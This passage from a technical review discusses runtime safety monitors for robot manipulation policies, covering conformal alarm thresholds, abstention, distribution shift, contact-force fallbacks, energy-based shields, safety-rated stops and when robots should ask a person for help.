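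A team can get such a bound by applying the rank formula to the peak score of each successful run. A quantile of the scores at individual steps would not give that bound. If 1% of steps exceed the threshold and steps are independent, about 63% of 100-step runs would raise an alarm. Scores in neighbouring steps are similar, so the real figure is lower, but a team can only measure it on whole runs.

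### Limiting unsafe actions by declining to act

Limiting false alarms does more to keep the robot productive than to prevent damage to the plug. Singh and colleagues try to limit unsafe actions directly with conformal risk control. This method extends conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to the average of any loss that can only rise, or only fall, as the threshold increases.

BOKBO builds on policies that sample several candidate actions and execute the best-rated one. Picking the best-rated action doesn't help when every candidate is unsafe, so BOKBO adds a small network that predicts whether the selected action will break a safety limit, nearly always the task's force limit. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the robot abstains from executing the action.

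To set the threshold, the researchers count the calibration decisions that the robot would execute and that turn out unsafe. With 375 calibration decisions and a 5% limit, the condition is

(executed and unsafe)/375 ≤ 0.05 − 1/376

The right-hand side is 0.0473, and 375 times that is 17.75, so the threshold may let through at most 17 unsafe actions. The subtracted term allows for the chance that the next decision is also unsafe. The robot should use the highest threshold that meets the condition. The paper's formula selects the lowest, but this is presumably a misprint, because the robot would then never act.

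A more serious problem is what the 5% refers to. The condition limits unsafe executions as a share of all decisions, including those where the robot abstained. Singh and colleagues claim a 5% limit among executed decisions, which is stricter:

unsafe share of executed decisions = (executed and unsafe)/(executed)

If the robot executes 300 of the 375 decisions and 17 of those 300 are unsafe, 5.7% of executed decisions are unsafe. In the main experiment the robot executed 78% of decisions, so a 5% limit on unsafe executions as a share of all decisions guarantees only a limit of 5/0.78, or 6.4%, among the executed ones. The robot could even execute just 20 decisions, 17 of them unsafe, and still meet the condition.

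The proof in the appendix doesn't close this gap. It cites the standard result for conformal risk control, then states the limit for executed decisions without dividing by the execution rate. The standard result can't directly cover the unsafe share of executed actions, because it requires a loss that never changes direction as the threshold rises. That share can fall when a higher threshold admits many safe actions, then rise again at still higher thresholds.

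The paper's results support the same conclusion. A conformal guarantee holds for any score, however poor. But in Singh and colleagues' tests, the limit among executed decisions held only 15% of the time when the score was the policy's confidence, and 12% when it was the disagreement between candidates. We would expect this from the condition as printed. At a base rate of 8.6%, about 32 of 375 decisions are unsafe. With a useless score, the robot can execute about half of all decisions before it reaches 17 unsafe ones, and 8.6% of those it executes are unsafe.

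A team can compensate by lowering the limit in the condition. If the robot executes at least 70% of all decisions and the team aims for 5% of those executed to be unsafe, it would set the limit to 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%, which allows 12 unsafe executions instead of 17. The team then has to confirm that the robot still executes at least 70% of decisions. The result is approximate because the execution rate is also an estimate.

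### How well the abstention rule worked

The trained predictor did much better than the guarantee requires. With data from 50 test configurations, the median unsafe share of executed actions was 2.7%, compared with 8.6% when the robot never abstained. Task completion was 70% instead of 68%. The researchers also repeatedly split the same recorded decisions at random into training, calibration and test sets. The unsafe share among executed test decisions stayed within the 5% limit in 86% of splits with 50 configurations and in 94% with 250. Individual deployments can still exceed this limit. In ten simulated deployments, the share ranged from 1.2% to 7.1%.

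The random splits may make the results look better than they are. Each of the 250 configurations produced five decisions, 1,250 in total, and the researchers tested five levels of action noise. If a configuration's five decisions show the same scene with different noise, a random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Splitting by configuration would avoid this.

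A simpler threshold, picked on held-out data without any guarantee, gave a median unsafe share of 3.4%, close to BOKBO's 3.1% at a similar execution rate. Its results varied more, with a 95th percentile of 14.3% compared with 6.1% for BOKBO. It used only a quarter of the calibration decisions, which may explain part of that difference.

A single threshold protects some tasks poorly. Three objects, the ketchup, the milk and the tomato sauce, accounted for 87% of the cases in which the limit failed. Singh and colleagues therefore also tested a separate threshold for each task, known as Mondrian calibration:

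| With 250 configurations | One threshold | Threshold per task |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions executed | 80% | 74% |
| Median unsafe share of executed decisions | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Splits within the limit, worst task | 71% | 93% |

Dividing 375 calibration decisions among ten tasks leaves about 38 per task. The same formula allows no unsafe executions with 38 decisions, and allows one only with at least 40. Each task's threshold therefore lies just below its lowest-scored unsafe decision, so a single unusual recording can determine it.

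The limit also applies to each decision rather than to each run. If a run contained 20 independent decisions, each with a 3% chance of being unsafe, 46% of runs would include at least one unsafe action. A team that cares about damaged plugs should calibrate on whole runs.

### When the calibration runs stop being representative

All these guarantees assume that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Otherwise, the new run may not be equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Suppose the threshold gives false alarms on a tenth of safe runs, and another tenth of the calibration runs have peak scores within 0.5 below it. Anything that raises every score by 0.5 would then roughly double the false alarms.

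An alarm threshold set on familiar scenes can stop working when the objects change. Lee and Har changed the objects' colour, texture or size but kept the old thresholds. For one set of tasks, the entropy of sampled actions still ranked failures well, with an AUROC of 0.848, but its balanced accuracy at the old threshold was only 54%, barely above the 50% that an alarm in every run would score.

Singh and colleagues measured several such changes in simulation:

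| Change after calibration | Splits within the 5% limit | Median unsafe share of executed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 2.7% |
| Five objects not used in calibration | 78% | 3.8% |
| A different task suite | 79% | 4.4% |
| More action noise than in calibration | 34% | 8.7% |
| Milk, left out of the predictor's training | 71% | 5.7% |
| Ketchup, left out of the predictor's training | 42% | 9.4% |

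The row for milk can't be right unless the researchers allowed some tolerance above the 5% limit. It says the limit held in 71% of the splits, but a median of 5.7% means that at least half of them exceeded it. The larger failures are still clear. With too much action noise, the unsafe share was about the same as under normal noise without abstention.

Wear causes a slower change. As the contacts in a socket loosen or its rim roughens, the forces and the robot's corrections drift from those in the calibration runs, but no single day looks unusual.

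Retraining the policy changes how the robot behaves and, for many monitors, what the score means. When Singh and colleagues applied a predictor trained on OpenVLA-OFT to π0-FAST, the limit held in only 42% of splits. A fine-tuned update is a smaller change than a different model, but the old threshold's guarantee doesn't cover it either.

The fallback also breaks exchangeability, even if nothing else changes. If the team recorded its calibration runs without interruptions, those runs may never have included the position from which the robot tries again after an alarm makes it back off. A 10% limit for uninterrupted runs may not hold for this second attempt.

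Alarms also distort later calibration data. If each alarm ends the run, only runs that stay below the threshold can count as successes. If the team recalibrates on those successes with the same 10% target, the new threshold cuts off another tenth of them. The true false-alarm rate then rises from 10% to 19%, and to 27% after one more round. To avoid this, the team can run the monitor silently in some supervised runs, with the hard force limit still active, and record what happens after each alarm.

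Published responses to distribution shift mostly involve recalibration. Xu and colleagues set new thresholds for each changed scene and leave adjusting the false-alarm target during use to future work. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating over a wider range of action noise than the robot will encounter. This helps only with changes the team has anticipated.

Adaptive methods update the threshold after each run. For a 10% false-alarm target, a simple rule raises the threshold by 0.9 units after a false alarm and lowers it by 0.1 after a successful run without one. The two movements balance when one successful run in ten triggers an alarm. As Feldman and colleagues note, conformal methods for changing sequences give somewhat weaker guarantees. They control the long-run error rate, so a new socket can still cause a burst of errors. Someone also has to establish which alarms were false.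 The rule can also adapt to wear. If worn parts make every insertion rougher but the runs still count as successes, the threshold will rise with the forces.

### How many alarms are real

Even a perfectly maintained false-alarm rate doesn't tell an operator how likely an alarm is to be real. That depends on how common unsafe runs are. The 8.6% that Singh and colleagues measured for individual actions can serve as an example for whole runs. Of 1,000 runs, 86 are unsafe and 914 are safe. If the monitor detects 80% of the unsafe runs and raises false alarms in 10% of the safe ones, there are about 69 real alarms and 91 false ones:

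69/(69 + 91) = 43%

The same monitor would look very different on other policies. The unsafe rates in the last two rows are those of π0.5 in SafeVLA-Bench:

| Unsafe runs | Real alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 8.6% | 69 | 91 | 43% |
| 22.4% | 179 | 78 | 70% |
| 48.8% | 390 | 51 | 88% |

A better policy therefore makes each alarm less likely to be real, even though the monitor hasn't changed. At 1%, an operator would see about 12 false alarms for every real one and might well start to ignore them.

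A real alarm can also come too late. If a quarter of the 69 real alarms sound after the force has passed its limit, the monitor gives a useful warning in 60% of unsafe runs rather than 80%.

### Letting costs choose the threshold

The conformal formulas turn a target into a threshold, but they don't say whether 2%, 10% or 30% is the right target. For that, the team needs the detection rate at each threshold and the relative cost of the two errors:

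cost per run = *u* · (1 − detection rate) · cost of a miss + (1 − *u*) · false-alarm rate · cost of a false alarm

Here *u* is the share of unsafe runs, and an alarm that comes too late to prevent the harm counts as a miss. Take three invented settings for one monitor, with 1,000 runs and 8.6% of them unsafe. The last three columns give the total cost, in units of one false alarm, when a miss costs 2, 5 or 50 times as much:

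| Setting | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Misses | False alarms | Miss costs 2 | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 2% | 50% | 43 | 18 | **104** | 233 | 2,168 |
| Middle threshold | 10% | 80% | 17 | 91 | 126 | **177** | 951 |
| Low threshold | 30% | 95% | 4 | 274 | 283 | 296 | **489** |

If a false alarm takes a minute to handle and a jam takes two minutes to clean up, the high threshold wastes the least time. If a jam ruins a part that takes 50 minutes to replace, the best threshold is one that causes false alarms in 30% of good runs. The best threshold changes when a missed jam wastes about 2.8 times as much time as a false alarm, and again at about 14 times.

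These break-even points depend on the unsafe rate. If a better policy reduces that rate to 1%, the high threshold remains the best choice until a miss is about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that improves its policy should recalculate the threshold and recalibrate the score.

Maximising balanced accuracy, or the equivalent Youden's statistic that Lyu and colleagues mention for setting their state threshold, gives the detection rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight. When 8.6% of runs are unsafe, this means treating one miss as being as bad as about 10.6 false alarms (914/86). That ratio may suit a cheap connector, but it is far too low for a part that takes a day to replace.

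The threshold calculation should exclude the limits for contact with people and the rated maximum force of any irreplaceable part. These limits need a separate stop that acts on the measured force without waiting for the learned score.

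## Choosing what the robot does when the alarm sounds

The right response depends first on how much time is left. When the arm pushes a part against something rigid, the force grows at this rate:

force growth = contact stiffness × speed

With a contact stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and a speed of 2 cm a second, the force grows by 200 N a second. If the force is 20 N below its limit, the robot has 0.1 seconds before it reaches the limit. At 15 commands a second, the policy sends one or two commands in that time. Over a chunk of ten actions, the force would rise by about 133 N.

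| Contact stiffness | Speed | Force growth | Time to use up 20 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 N/m | 20 mm/s | 200 N/s | 0.1 s |
| 10,000 N/m | 5 mm/s | 50 N/s | 0.4 s |
| 1,000 N/m | 20 mm/s | 20 N/s | 1 s |
| 1,000 N/m | 5 mm/s | 5 N/s | 4 s |

The contact force keeps rising until the arm stops, so delays use up part of the margin. In the first row, the force rises 4 N during the filter's 20-millisecond delay, up to 1.5 N during the wait for three readings at 400 a second, and another 2 N while the arm brakes at 1 m/s². The alarm must therefore be set at least 7.5 N below the limit, even if the computation takes no time.

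The robot's own controller has to respond first, without waiting for the policy, a remote server or a person. Slower parts of the system can then decide whether the robot should retreat, try again or ask for help.

### Why freezing can be unsafe

The effect of freezing the robot depends on what the controller holds still. If it holds the last target position and that position lies beyond a blocked plug, the controller's virtual spring keeps pushing the plug toward it. Moving the target to the plug's current position removes that push.

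This doesn't work on a stiff, position-controlled arm. At a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, a force of 20 N compresses the arm and the parts by 2 mm in total. If the arm holds its position exactly, they stay compressed and the force stays at 20 N. The arm has to back off by 2 mm to relieve it. Locking the brakes has much the same effect, which is especially bad if the arm has trapped someone's hand.

Opening the gripper carries other risks. A plug halfway into its socket will probably stay there, but a mug in mid-air will fall, and a bent part may spring out. The gripper should open only if something else supports the object.

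These conclusions follow from how the controllers work, not from experiments that compared the options. The same reasoning suggests a response for each contact regime, which a team should test on its own robot:

| Contact regime | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Free motion | Slow down and shorten the action chunk | Continue if a new image clears the alarm, otherwise stop |
| First touch | Stop advancing and lower the stiffness | Back off a few millimetres and measure again |
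| Search or sliding | Reduce the downward push | Lift off and retry from a slightly different position |
| Insertion | Stop pushing and lower the sideways stiffness | Retreat along the entry path, then retry a limited number of times |
| Seating | Stop pushing at the seating limit | Check the depth, and don't pull if a latch may have closed |
| Jamming | Move the target back to relieve the force | Withdraw slowly under a limit on the pulling force, and stop if the part resists |
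| Contact with a person | Stop and relieve the pressure | Don't retry |

Retreating along the entry path makes sense because the part has just passed through it. A tilted plug can still wedge on the way out, so withdrawal needs its own force limit. When the monitor's estimate of the contact regime is uncertain, as often happens at first touch, the safest default is to stop advancing and lower the stiffness.

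### Softening the arm

CompliantVLA-adaptor, Zhang and colleagues' system for adjusting the arm's stiffness, works at two speeds. About every half second, a general vision-language model such as GPT-4o-mini receives the camera images, the instruction and the measured force. It classifies the robot's state as free motion, approach, contact or retreat, and proposes a stiffness for each direction. According to the prompt, stiffness should be highest in free motion and lowest in contact. It should also be lower along the direction of travel than across it, so that a blocked part yields but stays aligned.

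The controller monitors the force 1,000 times a second and scales this proposal:

stiffness = proposed stiffness × α

The factor α is normally 1 and falls as low as 0.2 when the force exceeds a safe level. Zhang and colleagues do not use the slow model to respond to abnormal contact, because the force in the opening example would rise by 100 N in half a second.

Suppose the proposed stiffness is 1,000 N/m and the target lies 20 mm beyond a blocked plug. Lowering α from 1 to 0.2 reduces the push from 20 N to 4 N. But if the policy keeps moving the target forward at 30 mm a second, the force climbs by 6 N a second and is back at 20 N after 2.7 seconds. A developer should also limit how far the target can get ahead of the plug. With a maximum lead of 25 mm, the softened spring can't push with more than 5 N.

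Softening also makes some tasks harder. If a plug needs 21 N to seat and the spring stiffness is 200 N/m, the target must be 105 mm beyond the socket. This may be one reason most runs still failed under the 30 N rule even with the adaptor. On a real arm, the stiffness ranged from 400 to 600 N/m for wiping a whiteboard and from 800 to 1,000 N/m for pushing a 3 kg box. The force stayed within safe limits in both tasks, but Zhang and colleagues report no matching hardware runs without the adaptor.

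### An energy budget for every command

To seat the plug, the controller has to raise the stiffness again, which adds energy to a spring that is already compressed:

added energy = ½ · (new stiffness − old stiffness) · compression²

Raising the stiffness from 200 to 2,000 N/m at a compression of 50 mm adds 2.25 joules. A policy that keeps changing the stiffness can feed energy into the contact and make the arm bounce.

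Cao, Li and You (2026), in *PaCo-VLA*, use a VLA to choose the target object, the stage of the task, and the mass, damping and stiffness that the arm should imitate. A separate program, the shield, checks these values 250 times a second and treats every proposal the same way, whether it comes from the VLA, a simple rule or a random number generator:

1. It clips each value to a permitted range, such as 0 to 2,000 N/m for stiffness.
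2. It requires enough damping for any increase in the imitated mass, and reduces the increase if the damping can't go high enough.
3. It charges any increase in mass or stiffness to an energy account, called a tank. Energy that the damping absorbs refills the tank up to a maximum.

If the tank holds too little energy, the shield carries out only part of the change:

permitted share = (energy in tank − 0.5)/(1.2 × energy needed)

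The result can't exceed 1. The tank keeps a reserve of 0.5 joules, and multiplying by 1.2 overstates the energy each change needs by 20%. For the stiffness increase above, this gives 1.2 × 2.25 = 2.7 joules. With 1.85 joules in the tank, 1.35 are available, so the permitted share is 1.35/2.7, or one half, and the stiffness rises only to 1,100 N/m.

Cao and colleagues prove that the arm's imitated spring and mass, together with the tank, can't gain more energy than the contact supplies, apart from a small numerical error. The proof assumes that the arm stays within set bounds on displacement and speed. As they point out, it doesn't limit the peak force. For example, a spring with a constant stiffness of 2,000 N/m, compressed by 50 mm, pushes with 100 N without drawing any energy from the tank.

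PaCo-VLA therefore monitors the force separately. It reduces the speed to 40% when the sideways force reaches 15 N, and to zero at 25 N. If the force grows by 200 N a second at full speed, slowing down means it takes 125 milliseconds instead of 50 to rise from the first limit to the second. The published defaults also limit torque, impulse and sudden impacts, but not steady force along the direction of insertion, so a developer would need to add that limit. When the force reaches a limit or the VLA's proposal is more than 0.3 seconds old, the controller can raise the damping, lower the stiffness and pause the task.

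None of 1,000 deliberately bad proposals violated the damping rule after the shield's check, compared with 50.5% without it. This confirms that the rule works as designed but does not show that contact is safe. When Cao and colleagues applied the safety projection to π0.5's own actions, the share of simulated runs that stayed within all limits rose from 87.5% to 95.8%, while task success stayed at 26.4%.

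On a real arm, PaCo-VLA inserted 27 of 30 connectors, compared with 18 for a controller with only an energy tank and 11 for the shield without the VLA's information. None of the 90 runs crossed a force limit, so the experiment shows better insertion but not greater safety. In simulation, PaCo-VLA also had the highest success rate, 31.8%, but it stayed within the limits in only 95.3% of runs. A simple rule-based controller succeeded in 25.5% of runs and stayed within the limits in all of them.

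### Learned monitors and safety-rated stops

A software force limit like PaCo-VLA's isn't automatically a safety-rated stop. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Level d requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour. The level also depends on the system's structure, how well it detects its own faults, and measures against faults that several parts share. ISO 10218:2025 covers the safety functions of industrial robots, including protective stops.

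A learned monitor's error rate measures how often its predictions are wrong, which is separate from how often its hardware fails. Suppose a robot makes one insertion a minute, 8.6% of insertions are unsafe and the monitor misses 20% of those. The monitor then misses about one unsafe insertion an hour, even if no component fails. Conformal calibration can bound the rate of such misses if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show that the computer, the sensor cable or the stop circuit will work.

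The learned monitor may request a stop, but it must not be able to block the safety-rated stop, reset it or raise its limits. The safety-rated stop must still work if the policy's computer crashes.

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately, category 1 brakes under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 brakes but leaves the power on. After a category 2 stop, the controller can still relieve any contact pressure. After a category 0 or 1 stop, an arm with locked brakes may keep pressing until someone releases it. A team therefore has to assess clamping separately, even if the stop works as intended.

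### Refusing a task before moving

A robot has the most time to decide what to do before it starts to move. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) uses that time to choose between carrying out the task, examining the scene further and refusing. The method combines the embeddings of the first camera images and the instruction, then measures the distance from the result to the nearest of three clusters fitted to successful runs. A small network uses this distance to choose one of the three options.

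If the decision is to think, the vision-language model describes the objects, their positions and the steps of the task. The system adds this description to the instruction and scores the scene again. Unless the new decision is to act, the robot refuses.

Across 1,440 simulated runs with SmolVLA and π0, the robot refused 682 times, and in 641 of those the policy would have failed. Some of these refusals were easy to get right, because SmolVLA failed nearly every run under certain changes. But on one set of tasks with a changed environment, where SmolVLA succeeded in 30% of runs on its own, 18 of 19 refusals were still correct.

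On a real arm, 34 of 40 refusals prevented a failure. The robot accepted all 30 runs with familiar tasks and scenes, but when unfamiliar distractors were on the table, 4 of its 15 refusals were unnecessary.

The check delays the first movement by about 0.5 seconds, or 1.6 seconds if the system runs a reasoning step first. It runs only once, before the robot moves, so it might stop the robot from trying an unfamiliar socket but can't respond when a plug catches on the rim. Izzo and colleagues list this as a limitation.

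### Looking again sooner

Once the arm is moving, the policy can carry out less of each chunk when it is uncertain. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, estimate the uncertainty of every action in a chunk with a method called DUAC. Near the end of denoising, it measures how the predicted direction changes when the unfinished action shifts slightly:

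uncertainty = τ²/(1 − τ) · (*d* + τ · *s*)

Here τ is the remaining noise level and *d* is the number of dimensions. *s* is the sum, over those dimensions, of how fast the direction towards the finished action changes. If only one action is right, a shift of 1 mm changes the direction so that the path still ends at the same place, so *s* is −*d*/τ and the uncertainty is zero. If shifted paths end at different actions, the uncertainty is higher.

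DUAC then averages the uncertainty over the first action, the first two, the first three and so on, and cuts the chunk just before the largest rise. For uncertainties of 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 and 6, the averages are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2.67. The largest rise comes with the fifth action, so the robot carries out four actions and then takes a new observation.

This rule doesn't account for the overall level of uncertainty. If all six values were ten times higher, the robot would still carry out four actions. A contact monitor should therefore also shorten the chunk when the average is high.

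On LIBERO-PRO with displaced objects, DUAC raised π0.5's success rate from 47.2% to 49.2%. Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC), an earlier method that measures the entropy of 20 sampled chunks, reached 48.7%. DUAC took 204 milliseconds per decision, compared with 583 for AAC and 68 for fixed chunks. In the contact tasks of a kitchen benchmark, DUAC succeeded in 66.7% of runs, fixed chunks of 25 actions in 65.3%, and AAC in 59.8%.

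Ben-Ami and colleagues didn't measure force, and even DUAC takes twice as long as the 0.1 seconds available in the opening example. Shorter chunks are therefore best used during the approach, while the socket is still visible to the cameras, since another image may add little information once the plug hides the holes.

### Computing a safe action in advance

A latent safety filter can replace a dangerous action before the failure becomes visible. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, first train a world model to predict how each action will change what the cameras see. A classifier then gives each predicted state a margin, which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if a failure has already happened. From these margins the filter learns a value for every state:

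value now = min(margin now, highest value that any next action can reach)

A negative value means no action can prevent the failure. Suppose a robot is holding an open bag of sweets. After a sharp pull, the bag still looks fine, with a margin of 2, but every continuation ends in a spill with a margin of −1, so the value is −1. After a slow lift, the margin never falls below 4, so the value is 4. If the policy's action would lead to a value below a small threshold, the filter substitutes the action with the highest value. The filter learns these values inside the world model, so it needs no real spills beyond those in the training recordings.

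In a simulated task, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. A block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it, but with 50 runs in each condition, this difference could be due to chance. In one example, the filter predicted the fall 14 steps before the blocks were lying down.

On a real arm, a policy that had learned an unsafe way to lift a bag of Skittles often spilled about 85% of the contents. With the filter, some runs still had spills, and all of these except one lost less than 5%.

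The filter made 15 decisions a second on this robot. Between two decisions, the force in the opening example would rise by about 13 N, so the method suits spills and falling objects better than short force peaks. To protect a plug, it would also need recordings of damaged pins and probably force as an input.

The filter can overestimate safety in unfamiliar situations, because the world model may predict a safe outcome for an action absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. No training run had entered a certain danger zone, so when the car drove into it, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The filter makes such errors worse by searching for the action with the best predicted outcome.

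Their remedy trains several networks to predict the next state. When the networks disagree too much, the filter treats the state as a failure:

new margin = min(old margin, κ · (limit − disagreement))

For κ = 1, an old margin of 3, a limit of 1 and a disagreement of 1.5, the new margin is −0.5. The researchers set the limit with conformal prediction on held-out recordings. In a simulated task, the robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack without toppling it:

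| 1,000 simulated starts | No filter | Filter | Filter with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack fell | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Succeeded safely | 58% | 68% | 72% |
| Ran out of time | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Actions replaced by the filter | 0% | 7.2% | 37.7% |

The safer filter intervened about five times as often. The conformal limit bounds how often the filter wrongly flags familiar predictions as unfamiliar, but it doesn't bound how often the stack falls. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that no unknown disturbance occurs.

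### A fallback that doesn't need the camera

A latent filter uses the same images for its warning and its safe action. If glare or an unfamiliar scene makes those images misleading, its safe action may be wrong. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore requires a recovery region, a set of states in which the robot can stay safe using only the sensors that still work.

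The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first one and plans again. At every step it computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that start with the same movement. The fallback has to reach the recovery region within a fixed number of steps despite bounded disturbances. If the controller can't find such a fallback, it has to change the normal plan.

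In one simulation, a drone loses its position estimate while landing. A controller with a fallback plan has kept the drone high enough to abort the landing and fly away, but one without a fallback plan crashes. In another simulation, the drone has to cross a busy road and can land safely on either side. The controller with a fallback plan slows the drone before the road until it finds a plan that reaches the far side even if the camera fails. A controller that looks for an escape only after the failure lands the drone on the road.

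For a plug, the recovery region could be a position just outside the socket that the arm can reach using only its joint sensors and the wrist force sensor. The robot should start the insertion only while it can still retreat to that position. If a latch closes, pulling back is no longer safe, so the fallback must then be to stop pushing and keep supporting the plug.

The guarantee depends on detecting the perception failure in time. In the drone simulations, Sinha and colleagues assumed a perfect monitor. For a real monitor, they use conformal calibration to limit missed failures. Limiting the total miss rate to 5% requires at least 20 recorded perception failures.

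### Trying again

After a retreat, the robot may be able to correct the problem and continue. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate policy for such corrections, because a policy trained mostly on successful demonstrations may be unable to restore a disturbed scene. A software agent first causes failures in a simulated copy of the workstation, writes programs to correct them and records the successful recoveries.

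On the real robot, a vision-language model compares recent images with the initial scene. When it detects a failure, it names a correction, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg. If the recovery policy has learned that correction, it has a fixed time to carry it out. The vision-language model then checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt. If the recovery fails or no learned skill applies, the system requests a demonstration from a person.

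Across four real tasks, the average success rate rose from 23.8% to 77.5% after training on new robot runs and human demonstrations. It reached 87.5% when the robot could also use its recovery skills during the task, so most of the gain came from the additional training. On one task, the share of attempts that needed a person fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds of data collection.

These results measure task success, not the force applied during recovery. Pushing may free a caught ring, but it can bend the pins of a plug that is resting on the rim. An image-based check can also miss a bent pin or a crack inside the socket. The force limits should therefore stay active during recovery, and if the part may be damaged, the robot should inspect it or test it electrically before trying again.

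Each retry also adds risk. If every attempt has a 5% chance of bending a pin, three attempts have a 14% chance. A team can allow more retries if the previous attempt ended with little force and the robot changes something, such as the plug's position or angle. Repeating the same push after a jam is no more likely to work and could break the plug.

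## Handing control to a person

When retries run out, or the robot can't determine whether a part is damaged, a person has to take over. People are too slow to prevent the first force peak, so the automatic fallback has to relieve the force before they take over. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a walking robot, and after an alert it took 11 to 14 seconds on average before the robot was exploring effectively again.

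### When the robot should ask

Much of the work on help requests comes from a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot runs its policy, an expert corrects it in the situations it gets into, and the corrections are added to the training data. In the human-gated version, a person watches every run and steps in when necessary. In robot-gated versions, the robot asks for help, so the person doesn't have to watch constantly. With EnsembleDAgger (2019), the robot asks when the actions of several trained policies differ by more than a threshold. ThriftyDAgger (2021) bases requests on both novelty and risk, and lets the team set how often the robot may ask.

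Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, compared such an uncertainty threshold with a person's decisions in a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the person saw a need to intervene, but the uncertainty stayed below the threshold. Later, the threshold triggered an unnecessary request while a better-trained policy was handling a curve well. These are two selected moments, so they don't give an error rate.

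The adaptive intervention mechanism (AIM) learns from the expert's interventions. For each moment when the expert was in control, a network learns to give the expert's action a score of −1. It learns to give the policy's action a score of +1 if that action differs from the expert's by more than a tolerance. A second training term passes high scores back to earlier moments, so the robot can request help before it makes the mistake. The robot requests help when its action's score would rank in the top 5% of scores from its own recorded driving.

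Each robot-gated method could use about 2,000 steps of expert control:

| Method | Success after training | Share of training steps under expert control |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 24% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 55% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 21% |
| The expert itself | 84% | – |

AIM's share of expert control was slightly higher than ThriftyDAgger's, so its advantage probably comes from better-timed requests rather than fewer of them. Under the top-5% rule, the threshold falls with the scores as the policy improves, so a policy that no longer needs help may still trigger requests. A team could prevent this with a fixed minimum score. The expert in these tests was another neural network, which, unlike a person, never gets tired or reacts late.

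### Learning from labelled steps

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small transformer to detect when π0-FAST, controlling a real arm in a toy kitchen, needs help. For each action token, the transformer receives the entropy, the negative log-probability of the chosen token, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. From the sequence of these values, it determines whether the robot should carry out the action chunk or ask for help.

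The researchers compared two kinds of label. For dense labels, an expert marked every step where the proposed action would not advance the task. Weak labels record only whether the whole run succeeded. To learn from these, the detector combines its step scores *ℓ* into one score for the run:

run score = (1/6) · log Σ exp(6*ℓ*)

If three steps score 0, 0 and 1, the result is about 1.0, whereas the plain average is 0.33. One bad step is therefore enough to mark the run as a failure.

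They also tested conformal thresholds on the entropy of each step, with the aim of missing at most 20% of the steps that needed help. These are the results against the expert's step labels:

| Detector | Requests that were needed, familiar scenes | Needed help requested, familiar scenes | Requests that were needed, changed scenes | Needed help requested, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, dense labels | 80% | 78% | 73% | 43% |
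| Transformer, weak labels | 85% | 19% | 71% | 10% |
| Conformal threshold, dense labels | 32% | 82% | 45% | 75% |

In familiar scenes, the conformal threshold met its guarantee, missing only 18% of the steps that needed help. Karli and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction can't compete with the transformer, but the weakness was the entropy score to which the threshold was applied. The published rates imply that about 27% of steps in these scenes needed help, so random requests would have been right about that often, compared with 32% for the conformal threshold. A team could instead put a conformal threshold on the transformer's own score.

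In changed scenes, the two methods had similar F1 scores, 0.53 for the transformer and 0.56 for the threshold, but the transformer missed more than half of the steps that needed help. If missing a jam is far worse than making an unnecessary request, the simpler threshold method might be the better choice in those scenes.

The type of label also affects when the detector requests help. In failed runs, the first request came after 5.6 steps on average with dense labels and 7.9 with weak ones. But dense labels also led to more requests in successful runs, 0.71 per run compared with 0.12 for weak labels. Neither type of label measures harm, so a contact detector also needs force labels.

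### Asking only when help is useful

A request for help is wasted if the person can't improve the situation. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained their robot's network on the results of past help, using 134 simulated exploration runs. One part of the network predicts how much progress the robot will make alone, and another predicts its progress after help. These predictions shape what the network learns, while a third part determines whether the robot requests help.

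In training, the robot earns 1 point for each step in which it explores new ground and loses 1 otherwise. If it asks, a person helps and the explored area grows, it earns

reward = 1 + 10/(1 + e^−*growth*)

Any growth is therefore worth at least 6 points, even if the robot would have managed alone. To check whether the help made a difference, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help.

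In the study with people, each participant supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking the robot's object detections. They rated their workload with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire:

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
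| Time to recover | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

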